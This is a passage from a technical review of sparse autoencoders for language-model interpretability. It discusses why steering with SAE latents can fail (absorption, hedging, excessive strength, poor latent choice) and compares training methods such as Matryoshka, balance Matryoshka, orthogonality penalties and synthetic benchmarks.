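A simpler explanation is that the researchers steered with the wrong latents. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives each latent two scores, both based on the tokens that its decoder direction would promote if the model's output layer were applied to it directly. The input score measures how well these tokens match the text on which the latent fires, and the output score measures how well they match what the model writes when steered with that latent. Latents with high output scores were significantly better for steering, while those with high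 input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the concept.

This could happen even in a perfect dictionary, because a latent may correctly detect a word the model has just read while later layers use that information for something other than writing about it. The work covers single latents in the residual stream of Gemma 2 models.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used a supervised pipeline to select and label SAE latents, and reported that the resulting scores on the *AxBench* benchmark were close to those of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method. They also found evidence that a low L0 may not be crucial for steering, which is welcome because a low L0 causes many problems.

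These replies weaken the case against SAE directions in general, but they don't show that the distortions are harmless. A heavily hedged latent would promote a mix of concepts, so a method that selects latents by their effect on output might reject it without anyone identifying the hedging. Supervised selection also gives up part of the original appeal of SAEs, which was finding useful directions without labels. If the pipeline relabels latents by their effects, some of the gain may come from more accurate labels rather than better control of a concept chosen beforehand.

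### What activations can predict about an edit

Guo and colleagues compared two ways of predicting an edit's effect in four models. One fits a linear probe to ordinary prompts to estimate how the model's output changes with the latent, and the other uses the gradient of the output. The gradient predicted the correct sign for 91–97% of single-latent ablations that had an effect, compared with 17–35% for the probe.

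The probe's figures look worse than guessing, partly because the scoring counts a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe read only the last token of the prompt. In three of the four models, roughly a third of the latents selected by one discovery method had a real estimated effect but a predicted effect near zero, almost always because they never fired on that token.

Splitting and absorption could widen this gap because they leave related information in several latents. In a minimal example from Guo and colleagues, two parts of the activation always have the same value, but the model uses only the second. A probe on the first part predicts the output perfectly, yet editing that part doesn't change the output. They name splitting and absorption as possible sources of such dependence but don't measure either in their experiments.

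The gradient correctly predicted the direction of nearly all steering effects when the steering strength equaled the latent's highest observed activation. At five times that strength, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most latents. A quick gradient check is therefore useful for choosing latents but can't replace a test at the intended strength.

### Steering beyond a latent's normal range

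A successful edit can also be misleading. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) re-examined two published latents that track whether Gemma 2 2B recognises an entity such as a film or a basketball player. One of them fires on unknown entities. Steering with it at a strength of 400, roughly twice the length of the activation itself, raised the share of questions about unknown entities that the model declined to answer from 33.0% to 79.0%.

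They then changed the latent only at the last token of the entity's name. Setting it near the 95th percentile of its normal values raised the share by 1.5 percentage points (95% interval: −1.2 to 4.2). Setting it to the value reached in the published steering, which was higher than any seen without an edit, raised the share by 12.0 points.

Adding one unit of the decoder direction raised this latent's reading by only about 0.29, so Che and Li made their changes about 3.5 times larger to reach the intended reading. A plain clamp would have changed the activation less, so the small effect wasn't due to a weak edit.

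Two further tests exchange feature values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. Installation copies the value from an input that shows a behaviour into one that doesn't, and removal copies it in the other direction. A third test, rescue, disrupts the model at an earlier layer, then restores the feature and measures how much of the behaviour returns. Installation and removal results are expressed as fractions of the natural difference between the two conditions, and rescue results as fractions of the earlier disruption.

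| Edited representation | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not run |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | Not run |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Set of 147 subject–verb agreement latents, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

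The intervals for the two single latents all include zero. The known–unknown directions are differences between class averages. In Gemma, Che and Li took the known–unknown direction at the same layer and token as the unknown-entity latent and tested both on the same 148 pairs. Removing the direction eliminated 61% of the difference in behaviour, while removing the latent's contribution eliminated 7%. Much of the relevant information therefore lies outside that latent.

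Absorption would produce a result like this. For instance, a latent for one famous film might write part of the "known entity" direction, leaving little of it for the general latent to write. Splitting would also produce this result, as would a latent that never matched the concept well. Che and Li don't trace which other latents write the rest of the direction. The direction is also an imperfect benchmark, since installing it reproduced only about a quarter of the behaviour.

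The agreement latents show that SAE edits can pass these tests, but they are a set spread over six sites rather than a single latent, and they control a simple choice between two verb forms in a very small model. Even in this case, the results depended on how the values were written. When Che and Li searched for a change that made the encoder output the requested values almost exactly, installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56. The closer match made the edit less faithful because later layers respond to the activation, not to the encoder's output.

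### Predicting side effects

If distorted decoders cause side effects, their geometry should help predict them. Duan (2026) tested this in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, using 300 latents in each of four models. Duan added each latent's decoder direction at the last token of many short texts, then measured stability and collateral. Stability is how consistent the direction of the change in output logits is across texts. Collateral is the number of latents in a later SAE whose values change noticeably. The screening test divides this number by the size of the effect on the output.

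Duan then tried to predict both from properties that can be measured without steering, such as how close a latent's decoder direction is to its neighbours (crowding), how often the latent fires together with others, and how strongly its decoder direction would directly affect the output logits. The first two number columns below give the rank correlation between predicted and measured values. The last two compare, on new texts, latents Duan predicted to be clean with those predicted to be messy.

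| Model | Correlation, stability | Correlation, collateral | Stability, clean vs messy | Collateral per effect, clean vs messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.61 vs 0.54 | 3.49 vs 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.88 vs 0.80 | 0.68 vs 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.17 vs 0.21 (not significant) | 0.43 vs 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.22 vs 0.21 (not significant) | 0.21 vs 0.28 |

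In GPT-2, crowding was the best single predictor of collateral, with a correlation of 0.47. Splitting and absorption both create crowded decoders, but so does overlap between features in the model itself. The best predictor in Llama was the direct effect on the logits, and in Gemma it was the length of the encoder vector.

The results were weakest in Gemma 2 2B, the model in which researchers have documented absorption most thoroughly. This is some evidence against absorption as the explanation, though the small size of the edit may partly account for the weak results. Duan used a strength of 1, which is only about half a percent of the activation's length, judging by Che and Li's figure of 400 for twice that length.

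The collateral count also includes both wanted and unwanted changes. Steering towards a broad concept such as "France" should affect many later latents, so a high count isn't always a fault. Linking the side effects to absorption or hedging would require labelled concepts and a score for absorption or hedging on each latent, alongside its steering result.

### Latents that stand for an operation

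Some latents may have inconsistent effects because of the function they perform. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes value-like latents, which are tied to a fixed piece of information, such as the country a city is in, from pointer-like latents, which are tied to an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt.

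The experiments used three designs of SAE, each with about 65,000 latents, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The search for value-like latents used RAVEL, a test of whether an intervention can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about Paris, such as its language. The search for pointer-like latents used tasks with arbitrary answers. In one, the prompt contains a random sequence of words followed by a target word, and the model has to repeat the target when the sequence appears again.

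Hoang and colleagues ablated each latent in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits. The changes rarely lined up along one direction. Value-like latents more often produced changes within a few directions, while the changes from pointer-like latents mostly scattered. A correct copying latent should have scattered effects, because the word it helps to copy is different each time. Inconsistent effects are therefore weak evidence of absorption or hedging unless the researcher knows that the latent stands for a fixed concept.

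For the single relation between cities and countries, the selection procedure chose 2,828 latents in the TopK SAE and 12,900 in the ReLU SAE. A large number is expected because the test covers many cities, but absorption may also contribute. Some of these latents may represent individual cities and also write the country's direction, which would be absorption of the kind found in *short*. Nobody has checked them for it.

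### How strong is the case against each cause?

The table separates causes that researchers have tested by intervention from those supported only by correlation or by plausible argument.

| Possible cause | Evidence that it spoils edits | What would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Direct for first letters in Gemma 2 2B; conjecture for most other concepts | Ablate the absorbing latent with and without the parent direction |
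| Splitting | Correlation: letter edits work less well in wider SAEs | Edit one piece, then all of them, at the same total strength |
| Hedging | Conjecture: derived from toy models | Steer with and without the correlated direction |
| Poor choice of latent | Direct: latents with high output scores steer better | Compare several latents for one concept in the same SAE |
| Excessive strength | Direct: the unknown-entity latent mainly works beyond its normal range | Repeat the edit at values seen on ordinary inputs |
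| Reconstruction error | Possible: the error term preserves what the SAE missed | Measure the concept in the error term and remove it from there |
| Non-linear features | Possible: a single direction can't represent every feature | Edit a group of latents that covers the whole feature |

An edit can fail for several reasons at once. For example, a general latent might be inactive because of absorption, leading a researcher to raise the steering strength until other parts of the model respond. The failure would then appear to come from excessive strength. A study that reports only whether edits succeeded therefore can't determine why an edit failed, even if it covers thousands of latents.

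Successful interventions are also hard to interpret. Hoang and colleagues cite Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who found that SAEs with frozen, randomly initialised encoders and decoders did about as well as fully trained ones at causal editing and sparse probing. A test that gives random and learned directions similar scores is unlikely to distinguish a clean latent from a slightly hedged one.

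Reconstruction error matters most for removal, because the error term remains after an ablation. Che and Li mention an experiment by Cui and colleagues (2026) that recovered a suppressed behaviour by changing the activation while holding the edited latents fixed. Those latents evidently didn't control every route to the behaviour. The other routes could run through the error term, other latents or both.

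Non-linear features can make steering fail even when every latent has an accurate label. Suppose a model places the seven weekdays evenly around a circle, and an SAE has one latent for each day. A researcher who wants to change Thursday to Tuesday adds the Tuesday direction at its normal strength. The sum of the two vectors points exactly at Wednesday and is about 25% too long.

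## Methods that reduce absorption and hedging, and what they cost

Changing the training loss, or restricting the weights an SAE can learn, can reduce absorption and hedging because the loss itself produces them. Reducing one usually worsens reconstruction or increases the other. By contrast, no change to training can give a single clean direction to a feature that forms a circle.

### Tying the encoder to the decoder

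A tied SAE uses the same direction for each latent's encoder and decoder, so it can't learn the absorbed pair from the proof, where the parent's latent has f1 − δf2 as its encoder and f1 as its decoder.

If a tied SAE used the absorbed decoders, with latent 1 along f1 and latent 2 along (f1 + f2)/√2, latent 2 would fire at 0.71 on the input f1, because its encoder would respond to f1. On f1 + f2, latent 1 would still fire at 1. The squared errors would be 0.5 and 1 respectively, while latents along f1 and f2 would give no error on either input. Tied toy SAEs learn the true directions for a parent and child, even when ten features share nine dimensions.

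In that crowded case, the reconstruction error no longer falls to zero. If two features have a cosine similarity of 0.1 and both are present at strength 1, a tied encoder gives 1.1 for each. An untied encoder could tilt away from the other feature and give exactly 1. Tying therefore removes the SAE's main way of correcting for superposition.

Tying also doesn't rule out every solution with a gap. Two tied latents along (f1 − f2)/√2 and (f1 + f2)/√2 reconstruct both inputs exactly, and the first is inactive whenever the child is present. Their expected L1 norm is √2(p10 + p11), compared with p10 + 2p11 for the faithful pair. The distorted pair has the lower norm when the child accompanies the parent more than about 41% of the time.

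A TopK rule weakens the protection further. With k = 1 and tied latents along f1 and (f1 + f2)/√2, TopK keeps latent 1 on f1 (activation 1 against 0.71) and latent 2 on f1 + f2 (1.41 against 1). Both reconstructions are exact, but latent 1, the parent's latent, does not fire on f1 + f2 even though its encoder is correct. This gap comes from competition between latents, whereas the earlier one came from the tilted encoder.

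Tying doesn't help with hedging either, since hedging changes the encoder and decoder in the same way.

### Matryoshka SAEs and the cost of a gap

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, leave the two directions free and change the loss. They put the latents in a fixed order and train several nested dictionaries at once, like Russian dolls. If M is the list of dictionary sizes and x̂_m is the reconstruction from only the first m latents, the loss is

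L = Σ_{m ∈ M} ‖x − x̂_m‖² + α L_aux

The earliest latents appear in every term of the sum, and the last ones appear only in the final term. The early latents have to reconstruct the activation without the later ones, so training encourages them to represent general, common concepts.

To see why this discourages absorption, suppose the inner level contains only the "starts with S" latent and the outer level adds the "short" latent. In a faithful SAE, the inner reconstruction of *short* is f1, with a squared error of 1. Under full absorption, the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on *short*, so the inner reconstruction is zero and the error is 2. The "short" latent can't reduce this error because the inner reconstruction excludes it.

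With partial absorption, the inner error is 1 + δ². The added error grows with the square of δ, while the L1 norm falls in proportion to δ, so a little absorption still lowers the total loss of an SAE with an L1 penalty. The protection against absorption also requires a boundary between the parent and child latents. If both are in the same level, every reconstruction includes either both or neither, and the nested loss does nothing to prevent absorption between them. Bussmann and colleagues tried both fixed level sizes and sizes drawn at random for each batch. Random sizes would put a boundary between most pairs at some point in training.

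In a test on a tree of features in 20 dimensions, the parent latents of a standard SAE switched off when their child latents fired. In the random version of the Matryoshka SAE, the parent latents stayed on, and the decoder directions matched the true features with only small overlaps.

The results on Gemma 2 2B support the same conclusion. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores for absorption, sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL, especially at an L0 between 40 and 200. Their SCR scores generally rose with width, while those of most other designs fell. Of these metrics, the absorption score measures the gap most directly.

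At a low L0, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. Above an L0 of 200, they often had no advantage, perhaps because a high L0 already removes most of the absorption. On Pythia-160M, their advantage on SCR disappeared.

### Why the inner levels hedge

An inner level with 128 latents is a very narrow SAE, and narrow SAEs hedge. Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging.

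Absorption impairs ablation with a general concept's latent but not steering with it, while hedging impairs both. A method that reduces absorption but increases hedging could therefore make ablation of the concept more complete and steering towards it less precise.

To make the opposite effects of hedging and absorption on the parent's encoder cancel, Chanin and colleagues designed the balance Matryoshka SAE, which gives each level its own weight β_m:

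L = Σ_{m ∈ M} β_m (‖x − x̂_m‖² + λ S_m) + α L_aux

S_m is the sparsity penalty on the first m latents. Setting every β_m to 1 gives a standard Matryoshka SAE, and setting all but the outermost to zero gives an ordinary SAE.

The test used a toy model with a parent feature that fires on 25% of inputs and three child features, each of which fires on 15% of the inputs where the parent does. The SAE had four latents, and its single inner level contained only the parent's latent. With β = 0 for the inner level, the encoder for the parent's latent had negative components of all three children. When only the inner level trained that latent, which is equivalent to an infinite β, the components were positive. At β = 0.25 they roughly cancelled, and the SAE was nearly perfect. Each run started from the correct solution, so the experiment shows that training stays close to that solution at this β, but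 it doesn't show that training from random weights would find it.

### Children that need different weights

Chanin and colleagues then gave the children different probabilities of occurring when the parent is present (0.02, 0.2 and 0.5). The best single weight they found, about 0.17, left slight hedging of the most common child and slight absorption of the rarest.

A simplified calculation, which isn't in the paper, shows why. Let q be the probability that a child f2 is present when the parent is. Suppose the parent's latent fires at 1 on all of those inputs and writes f1 + h f2. The inner level has no latent for the child, so by itself it would choose h = q, the average amount of f2. The outer level can use the child's own latent for f2, and any h above zero causes an error of h² when the child is absent. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, the best compromise is

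h = βq / (β + 1 − q)

| Child's probability, q | h at β = 0.17 | h at β = 1 | h with the inner level alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Hedging increases steeply with the child's frequency, but the best amount of absorption doesn't depend on that frequency, at least in the simple family from the absorption proof. In that family, the reduction in the L1 norm and the extra error in the inner level are both proportional to how often the child occurs. A weight that balances hedging and absorption for a common child is therefore wrong for a rare one. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate coefficient for each latent, which they leave to future work.

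Balancing relies on a cancellation in the parent's encoder, but nothing cancels the child's component in the parent's decoder, so every steering edit still includes some of the child. A lower β reduces this effect. In the table, h falls from 0.33 to 0.13 for the most common child.

### Balancing on Gemma

Chanin and colleagues trained balance Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using BatchTopK with k = 40 and five levels ranging from 128 to 32,768 latents. The outermost level had a weight of 1, and each smaller level's weight was that of the next larger level times a fixed multiplier, so a multiplier of 0.75 gave the innermost level a weight of 0.32. They trained ten SAEs with different random seeds for each multiplier.

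A multiplier of about 0.75 gave better results on TPP, feature splitting and sparse probing than either a standard Matryoshka SAE or an ordinary SAE, and the absorption score stayed good. The researchers included parts of speech in the probing tests because such general concepts should be the most affected by absorption and hedging.

SCR instead improved at higher multipliers. Chanin and colleagues expected SCR and TPP to measure the same thing and say they don't fully understand the discrepancy. The two metrics also differed in earlier tests by Karvonen and colleagues, where TPP scores were best at an L0 above 400 but SCR scores were not. Both metrics did badly in Chanin's later audit, so the discrepancy might come from the metrics rather than the SAEs. The gains in sparse probing are better evidence for balancing than the SCR or TPP results.

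### Why width and L0 can't fix both

Changing the width can't remove both hedging and absorption, because an added latent that reduces hedging can cause absorption. For example, the added CSS latent that seemed to clean up the "rel" latent represents a more specific feature than "rel". With enough pressure towards sparsity, it could start to absorb "rel" on links to CSS files.

Raising L0 can reduce both absorption and hedging, but it helps only until the loss of precision outweighs the gain. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50–150 as a compromise between tasks. RAVEL scores were better at values above 400, while automated descriptions of latents were often better at a low L0.

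### Penalties on overlapping decoders

Other methods act on the child's decoder direction, which contains part of the parent's direction after absorption. To make interventions affect one concept at a time, *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds the squared dot products between all pairs of decoder directions to the loss of a TopK SAE. This penalty is zero for a pair of decoder directions that match two orthogonal features, and 0.5 for a fully absorbed pair, which has a cosine similarity of 0.71.

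A penalty of this form can't remove absorption completely in an SAE that also has an L1 penalty. For small δ, it adds about μδ² to the loss, where μ is its weight, while absorption lowers the loss by λp11δ. The loss is therefore lowest at δ = λp11/(2μ), which is small but never zero.

The penalty also pushes apart directions that really do overlap. *MetaSAEs* (2026) contrasts its approach with OrtSAE, another method that penalises high cosine similarity between decoder directions. *MetaSAEs* trains a second SAE on the decoder directions alongside the main one, and penalises directions that the second SAE can rebuild from a few parts. If a "short" direction has absorbed "starts with S", the second SAE should be able to rebuild it easily from those two features. A chance overlap between unrelated features should affect this penalty less.

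The details of an orthogonality penalty matter a great deal. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes an SAE with general latents at the top and more specific ones below. It penalises overlap between each top-level encoder and the decoders of the other top-level latents. But in the absorbed pair

e_1 · d_2 = (f1 − δf2) · (f2 + δf1) = δ − δ = 0

and e_2 · d_1 is also zero. The penalty is therefore zero for every amount of absorption in this family and can't discourage it. Any protection would have to come from elsewhere in the design, such as the requirement that the top level reconstruct the activation without the lower one. That requirement has a weight of 0.1, so it resembles the inner level of a balance Matryoshka SAE.

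*C²R* adds a loss term that rewards consistency across samples, and reports lower absorption than BatchTopK, Matryoshka and OrtSAE designs. It also reports the lowest feature composition (the average cosine similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour), though only marginally lower than OrtSAE's. The results held for a model with about 8 billion parameters, and were the best or close to best with twice the training data. These comparisons are the widest among the penalty methods, but they come from the paper that proposes the method.

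Low composition is also an ambiguous goal, because the true features can themselves overlap. In a synthetic data set with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, each feature's highest cosine similarity with any other is 0.15 on average, even after the directions were pushed apart. A perfect dictionary would have the same overlap, so a penalty that reduced it further would make the dictionary worse.

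### Reusing a core of latents

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, try to find general latents worth keeping and then protect them. They work on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with about 65,000 latents, in repeated cycles:

1. Train a Matryoshka SAE in which a core of latents takes part in every nested reconstruction.
2. Score each latent in the smallest reconstruction by its activation times the gradient of the model's next-token loss along its decoder direction.
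3. Keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score.
4. Freeze the encoder directions of that set as the core for the next cycle, and restart all the other weights.

After seven cycles, 197 latents had been in the core for both of the last two cycles. The researchers then trained new SAEs with the encoder directions of these latents frozen. As a check, they also trained an SAE with 197 random directions as its core, and the activity of that core fell towards zero during training.

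This design blocks absorption in two ways. A frozen encoder direction can't gain a negative component of a child, and in the main version the core latents are exempt from BatchTopK selection, so more specific latents can't displace them. However, the encoder biases can still change, and any hedging already in the frozen directions remains.

The new SAEs scored better than Matryoshka SAEs on absorption, RAVEL and some other metrics, but automated descriptions of their latents got much worse at the lowest L0. The core adds active latents, so Martin-Linares and Ling also trained versions that applied the usual limit to all latents, and found similar trends. Finding the core takes seven training runs of 500 million tokens each, although later SAEs can reuse it. The experiments covered one layer of one model.

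### Testing the designs on known features

All the comparisons on language models share the problem that nobody knows the true features. *SynthSAEBench* is the source of the synthetic data set mentioned above, and its features have several of the properties that cause trouble in practice:

| Property | Setting |
|---|---|
| Hierarchy | 10,880 of the features form 128 trees; children of the same parent exclude each other |
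| Strength | A child's strength rises with its parent's |
| Frequency | From 40% of inputs down to 0.05%, with rare features far more numerous |
| Correlation | Weak random correlations on top of the hierarchy |
| Active features per input | 34 on average |

The benchmark's recommended SAE size is only 4,096 latents. Most features therefore have no latent, as is probably true in a language model, and hedging is hard to avoid. The researchers trained five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds each. They measured how well each latent detects its best-matching feature (F1) and how closely the decoder directions match the true feature directions.

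Matryoshka SAEs scored highest on both measures, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs performed almost identically. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed best but had poor latents. As features became more crowded, these SAEs reconstructed better but their latents got worse, which suggests they were fitting the overlaps between features. The same designs stayed ahead on latent quality and on reconstruction with different correlations or a deeper hierarchy.

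Logistic regression probes, trained with labels for the 4,096 most common features, reached an average F1 of 0.974. The comparison is imperfect because an SAE's latents needn't correspond to exactly those features. But it shows that the activations contained information that the best SAE design missed, even though every feature was a linear direction. No L0 closed the gap, because raising it increased recall but lowered precision. Absorption, hedging and superposition all affect F1, so these scores can't separate their contributions.

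The ranking of SAE architectures depends on the data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with no hierarchy, and gave each SAE the correct width and L0. When all features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them, while Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs recovered almost none. With realistic differences in frequency, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7–9%.

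The nested loss in Matryoshka SAEs helps mainly by protecting parent features, so it's unsurprising that they lost their lead on data without any. Crowding probably better explains why BatchTopK and JumpReLU failed. By an approximation in *SynthSAEBench*, the nearest features overlap about two and a half times as much in the 100-dimensional data as in the benchmark's own data. It isn't known which of the two data sets better resembles a language model.

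Partly random SAEs scored 0.73 on RAVEL, a causal-editing test, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. The higher RAVEL scores of Matryoshka SAEs and their distilled versions are therefore weaker evidence of cleaner latents than their absorption scores are.
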